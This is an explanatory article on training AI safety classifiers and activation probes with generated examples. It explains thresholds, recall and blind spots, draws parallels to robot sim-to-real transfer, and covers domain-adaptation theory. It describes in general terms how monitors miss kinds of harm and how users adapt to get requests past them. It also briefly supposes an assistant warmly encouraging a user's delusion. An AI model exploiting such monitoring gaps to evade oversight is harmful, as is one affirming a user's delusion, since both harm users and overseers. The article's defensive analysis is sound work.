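# When synthetic data helps safety classifiers and when it entrenches blind spots

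## What safety classifiers are and where generated examples enter

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for signs of harm. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers alongside the language model that answers the user, and the scores determine when they refuse a request, cut off a reply partway through, or send a conversation to a reviewer. Developers need examples of both harmful and ordinary use to train a classifier, but serious harm makes up a tiny share of real conversations. Many developers therefore use a language model to write the missing examples, label existing ones, or do both. Training examples written or labeled this way are called synthetic data, and the language model that writes examples is called the generator.

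### What goes in, what comes out

A harm classifier takes a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should rise with the likelihood of harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build one. People collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, as defined by a written policy, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two. The policy is never part of the input, so the classifier can't directly learn a rule that no example illustrates.

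Many recent harm classifiers are guard models, which developers make by further training (fine-tuning) a language model on labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as an input alongside each case and reasons about how the policy applies. But it is slow and costly to run on all traffic, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can outperform it.

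Developers respond to a high score in different ways. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed requests that the classifiers flagged as touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over the traffic and sends whatever they flag to a slower reasoning model.

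An activation probe does a similar job from the inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest design, the linear probe, training finds one weight vector w. The probe multiplies each token's activation vector x by w and averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

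score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A further step maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and if that number exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes instead of continuing to answer. The monitored model has already computed its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. A probe can also act as a first filter. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the cases with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

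A reward model takes in a prompt and a candidate reply and returns a number that estimates how much a rater would like the reply. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), developers use this number to select training data, to rank alternative replies before showing one to the user, and, above all, to train another model. Because of this last use, a reward model that overrates a harmful kind of reply trains another model to produce more of it, whereas a harm classifier's miss lets one bad case through.

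### Why developers generate examples

The most obvious reason to generate examples is that real ones are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.01%, someone reading messages at random would have to read about ten million to collect a thousand examples. Paying people to write or label examples is slow, and *Fence* (2026), which describes small guard models for particular applications, says human annotation is often infeasible at the scale training needs.

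Sometimes real examples exist but can't be shared. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, but NNSA had to keep its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, generated prompts solved this problem. NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators and some example prompts at a level of classification it could share, Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases, and NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300 test cases.

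When a company forbids something it used to allow, it has no examples labelled under the new rule, and a traditional classifier needs retraining before it can enforce that rule. A generator can supply training examples the same day. *BARRED* (2026) trains a guard model entirely on synthetic data derived from a policy definition and a few unlabelled examples.

### From a written policy to a threshold

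Most pipelines begin with the policy, which developers break into narrow categories, often with a few hand-picked "seed" examples for each. *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model for text and images, expands such seeds into more prompts, replies, image-text pairs and languages. A list of topics is not enough for AI agents, which act through software tools. *RePolicy* (2026) samples a combination of tools and an environment, and a language model then uses them to write the entire episode, from the user's request to the results of each tool call. In both designs, the list of categories or tools largely determines what the generator will write about.

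Unsafe examples are hard to generate because most language models are trained to avoid harmful text. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that simply asking for "unsafe" examples yields text that reflects the generator's own safety training rather than the developer's policy. Much of the output is benign, and a model trained on benign text labeled unsafe learns to refuse too much. One solution is to use a generator that hasn't been trained to refuse, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

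Each generated example also needs a label. The simplest method is to use the label the developer requested, so a text written in response to "write a harmful example of category X" enters the training set as harmful, category X. Since the text may not match the request, careful pipelines check it again. *SingGuard* drops samples whose independent re-labelling disagrees with the intended label, and it rechecks translated samples because translation can weaken a harmful intent. *RePolicy* filters out impossible sequences of actions, labels that the episode does not support, and near-duplicates. Such filters remove slips, but if the generator and the second judge share a misjudgement, they agree and the wrong label stays. The filters also tend to discard cases on which two competent judges could differ, which are the cases that show where the boundary between labels lies.

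The developer then trains the classifier, usually on a mix of generated and other examples. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts, a generator produced the conversations that become malicious over several turns, and much of the harmless data came from real traffic.

The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on examples held back from training. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks.

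The inputs, the labels or both can be synthetic. In the nuclear project, a model wrote the prompts and government experts checked the verdicts. The reverse is common for reward models, and Zhong and colleagues trace it to a 2022 project in which people judged which replies were more helpful while a language model judged which were less harmful. *BARRED* calls the problem with synthetic inputs diversity and the problem with synthetic labels faithfulness. When inputs lack diversity, some kinds of example are missing from the training set, and how the classifier handles them depends on what it learned from the others. Unfaithful labels are worse in that they train the classifier towards the wrong answer, and adding more data from the same source reinforces the error. But they are easier to deal with, because an expert can find wrong labels by reviewing a sample of the training set, which won't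 reveal the examples it lacks.

### Recall, false alarms and rare harm

Suppose a classifier scores seven messages. The three harmful ones receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four harmless ones receive 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
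| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 0 of 4 | 0% |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Here there are twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message at 0.9 outscores all four harmless ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Although this is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, a developer who can tolerate no false alarms would catch only one of the three harmful messages.

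For this reason, many studies also report recall at a fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that only, say, 1% of harmless cases are flagged, then measure the share of harmful cases caught. This measure and AUROC can change by quite different amounts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam from between one and ten real spam emails, then added spam written by the language model GPT-4o-mini. When this expanded the set of spam examples twofold, their five best probes gained an average of 0.026 in AUROC but 0.104 in recall at a 1% false positive rate, roughly what twice as many real examples would have given.

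Even a 1% false positive rate is far too high for most deployed systems. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, a million messages would include 500 harmful ones and 999,500 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 450 of the harmful messages and 9,995 of the harmless ones, so about 22 of every 23 flags would be false. If raising the threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 60%, the classifier would flag 300 harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones. Three in four flags would then be correct, but the classifier would miss 150 more harmful messages. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

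How strict the threshold must be also depends on what happens after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade whose first stage uses little compute and can raise many false alarms, because it only sends the exchange on to a better classifier. In one version, the first stage sent on about 10% of traffic. A later version, with a probe as its first stage, ended up flagging 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic could set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously, at a level that triggered in just under 5% of sessions, partly because flagged users got an answer anyway. Users still felt the effects, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% within two months. For cybersecurity in the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin and accepted that some benign uses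 would stay blocked.

### Blind spots

A strict threshold always lets through some harmful cases that score just below it, and a developer can catch these by lowering it. OpenAI reports such failures in ChatGPT, where content got past a block because the classifier underrated its severity, and the company responded by tuning the thresholds. A blind spot is a kind of harmful case that a classifier systematically misses, where a kind is a group of cases that share a situation and a form of harm, such as an AI agent's deception about a failed tool call. If a whole kind scores as low as everyday traffic, no threshold that users would tolerate can catch it. The classifier's overall recall can still look good, because missing a kind that makes up 2% of the harmful test cases lowers recall by at most two points.

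Blind spots in a classifier trained on synthetic data can have three sources, and the most obvious is a kind of example that the generator never wrote. The Gemini probes illustrate this, although in their case long prompts were left out deliberately to reduce computation. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attack prompts and 88% of attacks buried in very long ones when it was trained only on short prompts. A probe of the same family trained with long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks. But a missing kind of example does not always create a blind spot. A different probe design, also trained without long prompts, missed only about 5% of the long attacks. A training set's coverage therefore depends both on which kinds of example it contains and on how well training on them transfers to the kinds met in use.

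A generator may also write the right kind unrealistically. *Fence* names this as the main difficulty with generated data, which may differ from real use both in meaning and in how often each sort of case occurs. In the spam experiments, expanding the real examples tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse than a modest expansion did. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style, and on reading the generated emails they found some of them highly similar. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so this is mild evidence about subtler harms, and what it suggests about them is not reassuring. The nuclear classifier met the same difficulty from the other side. On generated prompts it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false alarms, but in real traffic it flagged harmless talk about news from the Middle East, a grey area that clear-cut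 generated examples had not captured. (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the synthetic prompts served for training as well as testing; Anthropic's own account mentions only testing.)

Finally, an example may be present and realistic but have the wrong label. Suppose a model that labels conversations treats an assistant's warm encouragement of a user's delusion as good support. Every such conversation then enters the training set as harmless, and the classifier learns to allow them. Human labels are also imperfect. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to people in distress, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. But people who disagree tend to err in different directions, while a single model labelling a hundred thousand examples can make the same mistake in all of them.

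Developers will keep generating examples because they often have little other data on the rarest and gravest harms. They need to know when these examples make a classifier better on real cases and when they instead pass on the generator's omissions and misjudgments.

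## What robots trained in simulation show about variety and realism

Roboticists faced the same problem decades before language models could write training data. Practice on a real robot is slow, and an untrained robot moves almost at random, which can damage the machine or hurt someone nearby. A simulator calculates how a robot and its surroundings would behave, so it can provide as much practice as the available computers can run. But a controller (the program that turns sensor readings into movements) often works well in simulation and badly on the real robot, a drop in performance that roboticists call the reality gap. Their experiments are useful for thinking about safety classifiers because roboticists can test on a real robot whenever they like, while real examples of a rare harm aren't available on demand.

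### Where the term comes from

The name goes back to *Noise and the Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995). They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, using measurements of the real machine's motors and sensors. They then used artificial evolution, which repeatedly selects and mutates the better candidates, to produce small neural networks that avoided obstacles or drove towards a lamp. They evolved some controllers with no random noise in the simulated sensors and motors, some with as much as the real robot showed, and some with twice as much.

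The researchers marked each controller out of ten for how closely its behaviour on the robot matched its behaviour in simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average was 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light seeking, the averages were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The marks are subjective and each average covers only five runs, but individual failures show what went wrong. One controller that evolved without noise circled its arena in exact ninety-degree turns. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it left the circuit and hit objects on the side where its network ignored the sensors. Another controller, evolved with double noise, moved forward only when noise pushed two light sensors over a threshold at the same time. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

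Both controllers relied on something that was true only in the simulation. A classifier trained on generated text runs the same risk if it learns a pattern that only the generator produces.

### Varying the simulation instead of perfecting it

Simulators can't be fully accurate, because nobody can measure everything about a robot and its surroundings. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested domain randomization as an alternative to a more accurate simulator. The model trains in many randomly varied simulations, so that the real world may look like one more variation.

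The developer first chooses which parameters of the simulator to vary, such as the friction of a surface or the colour of a table, and sets a range for each. Before every training episode, or every image, the computer draws a value from each range and builds the corresponding world. The model trains on a long series of such worlds and then goes to work on the real robot with no further training. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective as

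maximise over θ the average of J(θ, ξ), with ξ drawn from p

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, ξ for one draw of the simulator's parameters, p for the distribution that the developer's ranges define, and J for how well the model performs in that world.

Tobin and colleagues applied this to finding an object on a table from a single camera image. They did not try to make the simulated images photorealistic. Every surface got a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, the lights and camera moved between images, and up to ten irrelevant objects ("distractors") were on the table with the target. They trained a detector for each of eight geometric shapes and tested the detectors on 480 real webcam images. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the detectors found and picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

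They then tested the method with parts removed. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. More images did help in other experiments, up to about 50,000, but adding images could not make up for having too few textures.

The training images also had to include distractors, the other objects around the target, but these didn't have to resemble the real ones. When Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of training, the error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm on real images of the target alone, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when there were distractors on the real table. Testing only on images without distractors would barely have revealed the problem. A detector trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes ignored food packages it had never seen, and the robot grasped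 the can in 9 of 10 attempts.

### Where realism pays

Realism can still improve results when training images are varied. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) rendered the same kind of scene at eight levels of quality, with 30,000 training images per level for each object. The models had to estimate an object's position and orientation in real photographs. At the crudest level, which had no directional lights, the average position error across the image plane was 4.37 cm. Directional lights cut it to 1.44 cm, medium-quality shadows brought it to 0.83 cm, and the best level reached 0.53 cm. A top-quality image took 27.2 milliseconds to render and a crude one 8.4, so they also compared mixtures under a fixed time budget. Making a quarter of the images high quality lowered the error substantially, but raising the share further had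 no consistent effect.

In a second experiment, Alghonaim and Johns assumed that the developer knew nothing about the background or the clutter. Training images with both random textures and distractors gave the best results on real photographs. Using real photographs as backgrounds worked about as badly as using plain colours. A model can use light and shadow to help work out where an object is and how it is turned, but a photograph behind the object contains no information about either. This would explain why realism helped so much in one experiment and so little in the other, though they did not test this directly. Even the best models failed in very dark scenes, in extreme clutter, and when a distractor had the same colour as the target.

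Varying some properties of a simulation also helps more than varying others. In *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), the range of lighting had little effect on how accurately a model located a cube, but the range of object colours had a large effect. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found the largest gains from varying the camera's position and the height of the table. Varying the background and lighting helped modestly on its own and more when combined with these spatial changes. In the 2023 experiments, a model trained only on randomized simulated images also outperformed one trained on a limited set of real images.

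### A robot hand and ranges that widen themselves

Setting dozens of ranges by hand is tedious and error-prone. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their controller started training in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. At intervals, the training program picked one parameter, fixed it at the edge of its current range, and measured how well the controller performed. The program widened the range if the average result was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if the result was below a lower one. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real hand would only operate at 9.8.

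Before trying the cube, they had the hand turn a block to one requested orientation after another and counted successes, up to 50. Each simulated score below comes from 500 trials, and each real one from 10.

| How the training ranges were set | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
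| Automatically, longer and at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, which favored the first controller. A developer comparing the first two controllers on that test alone would have chosen the one that failed on the robot. Simulated results were even more misleading for the vision models. Without randomization, the model misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

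The best controller completed a full scramble of the Rubik's cube, which is as hard as solving it, in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half a scramble in 6 of 10. It used sensors inside the cube that tracked how the faces were turned, and it never completed a full scramble with cameras alone. Akkaya and colleagues also retested a controller from their earlier work with the block. It averaged 4.0 successes, down from 18.8 in the original tests, presumably because the hardware had changed.

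Part of the controller's success came from memory, because its network carried information forward from one moment to the next. In simulated trials, its cube flips gradually became about 1.6 seconds faster than the first. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. A small separate network, used much like an activation probe, could predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with more than 80% accuracy. The controller had therefore learned to pick up clues about the world it was in and adjust its movements, rather than relying on a single way of moving that worked everywhere.

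### What theory can promise

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved when this should work. Take a set U of N simulators and assume that one of them, u*, behaves exactly like the real world, though the developer doesn't know which. A controller π acts for H steps, and V(π, u) is the total reward it can expect in world u. The sim-to-real gap compares π with the best possible controller for the real world, π*:

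Gap(π) = V(π*, u*) − V(π, u*)

Domain randomization, in its ideal form, returns the controller π_DR with the highest average V over all N simulators. The theorem bounds its gap:

Gap(π_DR) ≤ c · D · √(N³ · H · log(N · H))

Here c is a constant and D is a limit on the expected number of steps a suitable controller needs to get from any state to any other. The total reward available grows in proportion to H, but the bound grows only a little faster than √H. If the robot runs four times as long, the bound on its loss per step falls by roughly half. When every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows even more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of H.

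The result requires a controller with memory. It can take some time to identify which world it is in and then act accordingly, so the initial uncertainty matters less relative to everything it does afterwards. Without memory, the controller may repeat the same mistake for all H steps.

Suppose some controller loses at most C in every simulator, compared with the best controller for that simulator. Since π_DR has the highest average reward, its average loss is also at most C, and its losses across all N simulators add up to at most N · C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real world is at most N · C. The factor N is there because a low average loss over a large set still allows a high loss on any one member, which is true outside robotics too.

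For infinitely many simulators, which is the normal case when friction can take any value in a range, Chen and colleagues replace N · C with

C / p + L · ε

where p is the probability that a random draw lands within distance ε of the real world, and L measures how fast performance changes with distance. The real world needs close neighbours that training actually samples. If it has almost none, p is close to zero and the bound promises nothing.

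Real robots don't meet some of these assumptions. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds of this type require, at minimum, that the number of possible actions be finite, whereas most robots can apply any force within a range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) write in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* that the bound grows quickly with the number of simulators, partly because uniform randomization ignores any data from the real system. The theorem explains why training in simulation can work, but a developer can't use it to choose the randomization ranges.

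### When wider is worse

Each added variation makes the task harder to learn. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a controller trained across very different conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so move cautiously even on the robot it was mainly meant for. A small amount of variation can still improve results considerably. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pole while its mass and motor response varied by up to 10%. The controller trained with this variation earned less reward during training than one trained on fixed values (398 against 428), but more across 1,000 varied test episodes (643 against 440). Rewards varied widely between episodes, and the test took place in simulation.

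Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, found that too much variation in simulation can prevent a robot from learning a task. A simulated robot arm learned to open a cabinet drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm. As they raised the standard deviation towards 10 cm, the arm still learned to reach the handle but no longer opened the drawer. In another task, where the robot had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, wide ranges produced pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it, so no controller could have learned anything useful from those simulations.

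The Rubik's cube project got its best results from the widest ranges, which seems to contradict this. But Akkaya and colleagues widened a range only after the controller could handle its current limit, which tends to keep out impossible worlds, and they trained on a far larger scale. When they instead trained from scratch on fixed ranges, wider ones took longer to learn. How much variety is too much therefore depends on the size of the model, the length of its training and the order of the variations.

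Recent robotics work mostly avoids randomizing every property over a very broad range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises developers to measure the robot's important properties first, randomize around whatever remains uncertain, and test on settings held back from training. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a compromise that randomizes fewer parameters than a comparable project, but each over a wider range. Randomizing the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle. In simulation, controllers trained with and without randomization performed about equally well, so simulated scores were little help in deciding whether to randomize at all.

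Widening the range of a simulator's parameters don't help with an effect that the simulator leaves out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing these parameters amounts to adding some pattern of extra turning force at the robot's joints, and that the simulator's equations fix which patterns can occur. If the simulator's model of a motor has no term for a certain type of friction, no setting of the other parameters produces that friction. The paper's solution is to add forces from a small neural network whose output depends on what the robot is doing, and whose weights are redrawn at random for each episode. These forces don't imitate the missing friction, but they make the controller less dependent on its absence. On a 100 kg humanoid robot, controllers trained this way coped better with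 unfamiliar conditions than controllers trained with ordinary randomization.

### Correcting the ranges with a few real trials

A developer who can run the robot, even briefly, can use the results to decide where to centre the ranges. Chebotar and colleagues began with narrow ranges, trained a controller in simulation and ran it three times on the real robot. They then ran the same controller in thousands of simulated worlds and compared the recorded movements with the real ones. They gave more weight to parameter values that reproduced the real movements, limiting the size of each update so that the new worlds stayed close to those the controller had trained in, and then repeated the cycle. After two rounds, the robot swung the peg into the hole in 90% of 20 trials. After one round on the drawer task, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

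The robot doesn't have to run during training if recordings already exist. Fickinger and colleagues studied a method that takes a fixed set of real recordings and chooses the distribution of simulator parameters that makes them most probable. They proved that the estimate approaches the true parameters as the number of recordings grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the simulator matches reality and that the recordings are enough to identify it. Both methods find better values for parameters already in the simulator, but they can't add missing ones.

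### How far this carries over to text

In the closest parallel to robot training, the generator acts as the simulator, each generated conversation is a sampled world, and the classifier is the model that has to handle real conversations. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the robotics method directly, but to AI agents rather than classifiers. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text, mismatched motors with temporary tool errors, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools, then trains on examples containing these disturbances. The method suits agents well because a developer can list the disturbances and apply each one deliberately.

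It is reasonable to expect several of these findings to hold for harm classifiers. Ten thousand conversations built on twenty situations are a lot like ten thousand images with twenty textures, and a developer shouldn't expect the number of conversations to make up for the lack of different situations. The spam probes that got worse after heavy expansion of a few real emails fit this pattern. Leaving something out of the training data may do no visible damage until it turns up in use, as the distractors did, which is a good reason to report results for separate groups of conditions as well as the average, as *Physical AI* advises. Realism should matter most in the details that decide whether a conversation is harmful. Accurately showing how a person in distress approaches the subject may help a classifier more than imitating users' typing errors.

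The theorem's averaging argument applies to classifiers almost unchanged. Suppose a kind of harm makes up a share p of the training set, and some classifier exists whose excess error on every kind is at most C. If training finds the classifier with the lowest average error, its excess error on that kind is at most C / p. For a kind that makes up 1% of the examples, this bound is 100 times C. For a kind that is absent, there is no bound, and the result depends entirely on how well training on the other kinds transfers to it, which researchers have to measure on actual conversations.

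The rest of the theorem does not carry over so easily. A robot with memory can try something, observe the result and adjust, while a harm classifier usually scores a conversation without getting feedback on whether the score was right. But the text often shows what kind of case the classifier is scoring, whereas a robot can't detect friction until it touches something.

A larger difference is that a simulator has a list of parameters, and a developer can see the range of each one, sample it evenly and widen it. A prompt to a generator can specify a topic, a type of user and a set of tools, and *RePolicy*, with its sampled tools and environments, comes fairly close to a simulator in this respect. But whatever the prompt leaves open depends on the generator's tendencies, which have no ranges that anyone can inspect. Asking for more variety may produce new names and settings around the same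 few plots. A missing situation is also hard to notice when no parameter represents it.

Simulators also supply correct labels. The simulator sets the cube's position, so the label is exact, and repainting the table doesn't change it. In a conversation, though, changing the circumstances can change the right label. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine may be routine from a nurse on a ward and a warning sign from someone who has just described feeling hopeless. A developer who varies the situations widely therefore has to judge each label again, and the variations that add most to coverage are often the hardest to label.

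A robot's performance usually doesn't depend on whether its input looks simulated. *Physical AI* reports that the best controllers can distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, and that a modest visual difference between the two helps, apparently because the controller can then apply the right physics to each. But a difference in style between synthetic and real examples can mislead a harm classifier. If most of the harmful examples come from a generator and most of the harmless ones from real traffic, the classifier can label nearly all of its training set correctly by recognising the generator's style. It would then learn very little about harm and give low scores to real harmful messages, which lack that style.

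Real trials are also much harder to get. Chebotar and colleagues could correct their simulation of the swinging peg with three real runs per round because they were adjusting 35 numbers, and each run gave information about many of them. A developer can't arrange three real cases of a rare harm, and a case that does occur may reveal one missing situation but nothing about the others.

Finally, people can adapt to a classifier, whereas friction doesn't change when a robot learns to cope with it. Some people whose requests are blocked will look for a version that gets through, and those who find one may share it. A kind of request that was rare both in training and in last month's traffic can therefore become common because the classifier misses it. This makes a low average error on past traffic weaker evidence of future performance than a robot's success rate. The comparison with robots works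 better for classifiers that detect signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, since many of the people showing those signs aren't trying to avoid detection.

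## How a gap in the training examples becomes a missed harm

A classifier's overall recall is an average over the kinds of harm it meets, weighted by how common each kind is. If kind k makes up a share sₖ of real harmful cases, and the classifier catches a fraction rₖ of them, then

recall = s₁·r₁ + s₂·r₂ + … + s_K·r_K

Suppose real harm comes in ten equally common kinds. The training set covers eight, and the classifier catches 95% of cases of those kinds but only 10% of cases of the other two. Its overall recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. If the developer generates more examples of the eight covered kinds and raises recall on them to 97%, overall recall rises only to 79.6%. Even perfect recall on those eight would raise it only to 82%. Raising recall on the two missing kinds to 50% instead, which is still poor, would bring overall recall to 86%.

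Each kind's share of harmful cases can also change as people adapt to the classifier. If the two neglected kinds grew from a fifth of all harmful cases to half, recall would fall from 0.78 to 0.525 even if the classifier stayed the same.

Some changes in training improve a classifier on the kinds of harm its training examples cover but make it worse on other kinds. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their spam probes on one to ten spam emails, together with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 ordinary emails. For the five best probes, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equal number raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 0.093 on new emails. It lowered recall by 0.031 on spam text messages, which the probes had not trained on.

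A developer who relies on overall scores may also stop training at the wrong point. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on images, text and medical data, and measured each model's accuracy on the subgroup it handled worst. On six datasets, they compared rules for choosing when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left accuracy on the worst subgroup an average of 15 points below what the best stopping point would have achieved. Stopping when accuracy peaked on whichever label the model handled worse reduced that gap to less than 2 points, and this rule needs no information about subgroups. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the gaps were 13.7 and 3.2 points, respectively.

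### Rare kinds and absent kinds

A training set may lack a certain kind of example because the generator produces it rarely or never. If that kind makes up a share q of the generator's output, the probability that n independently generated examples include none of it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of the generator's output (q) | Chance that 590 examples contain none | Chance that 5,000 examples contain none |
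|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Generating more examples will soon produce a kind of harm that makes up 0.1% of the generator's output. It helps little with a kind that makes up 0.001%, and not at all with a kind the generator never writes. A single example may also be too few to learn from, and getting ten examples of a kind with a 0.1% share takes 10,000 generated examples on average. But the share depends on the prompt as well as the generator. If a developer asks for that kind in one prompt out of ten, a hundred prompts should produce about ten examples, as long as the generator complies. Developers can only do this for kinds of harm they have thought of.

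A developer can estimate how much of the generator's range a sample has missed without knowing what is missing. The classic Good-Turing method divides the number of kinds of conversation that appear exactly once by n, the number of conversations in the sample. If 12 kinds appear exactly once among 590 conversations, the next conversation has roughly a 2% chance of belonging to a new kind. The expected value of this chance is the sum of q(1 − q)ⁿ over all kinds, where q is the probability that the generator produces a given kind. Lee and Böhme (2024) prove in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the expected counts of kinds seen once, twice and so on determine almost all of this sum.

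A kind of harm that the generator never produces has q = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. The estimate can therefore be close to zero, and correct, even when the training set lacks a kind of harm that users run into every day, because the estimate measures only how completely the developer has sampled the generator.

Rare and absent kinds of examples also call for different repairs. A developer can give more weight to a rare kind, or sample it more often. Yang and colleagues found that balancing the groups while a model learned its internal features brought a small gain for subgroups that were under-represented in training. For subgroups that were entirely absent, rebalancing did slightly worse than ordinary training, since there were no examples to reweight. Pretraining on larger and more varied datasets did help their image models on the worst-performing subgroups. This is mildly encouraging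 for guard models and probes, which build on language models already trained on a wide range of text. A kind that is missing from the synthetic data may still resemble something the underlying model has learned.

### Why a classifier can succeed on a kind it never saw

The theory of domain adaptation studies when a classifier trained on one source of data works on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved what has become the standard bound. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, such as all linear probes on one layer of a model. Write S for the generated data and T for the real data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

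error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + 4·√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The first term on the right is the error on generated cases, which the developer can measure.

The second term, ½·d(S, T), measures only the differences between generated and real cases that classifiers in H can detect. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on generated cases and how often they disagree on real ones.

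The square root term accounts for error in the developer's estimate of d from m unlabelled cases of each sort. It grows with the VC dimension v, which measures how flexible the classifiers in H are, and shrinks as m grows.

Finally, λ is the lowest combined error, on generated plus real cases, that any single classifier in H can achieve. Call that classifier h*.

On real cases, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½·d higher than on generated cases, where it is at most the sum of their two errors. Adding these inequalities proves the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

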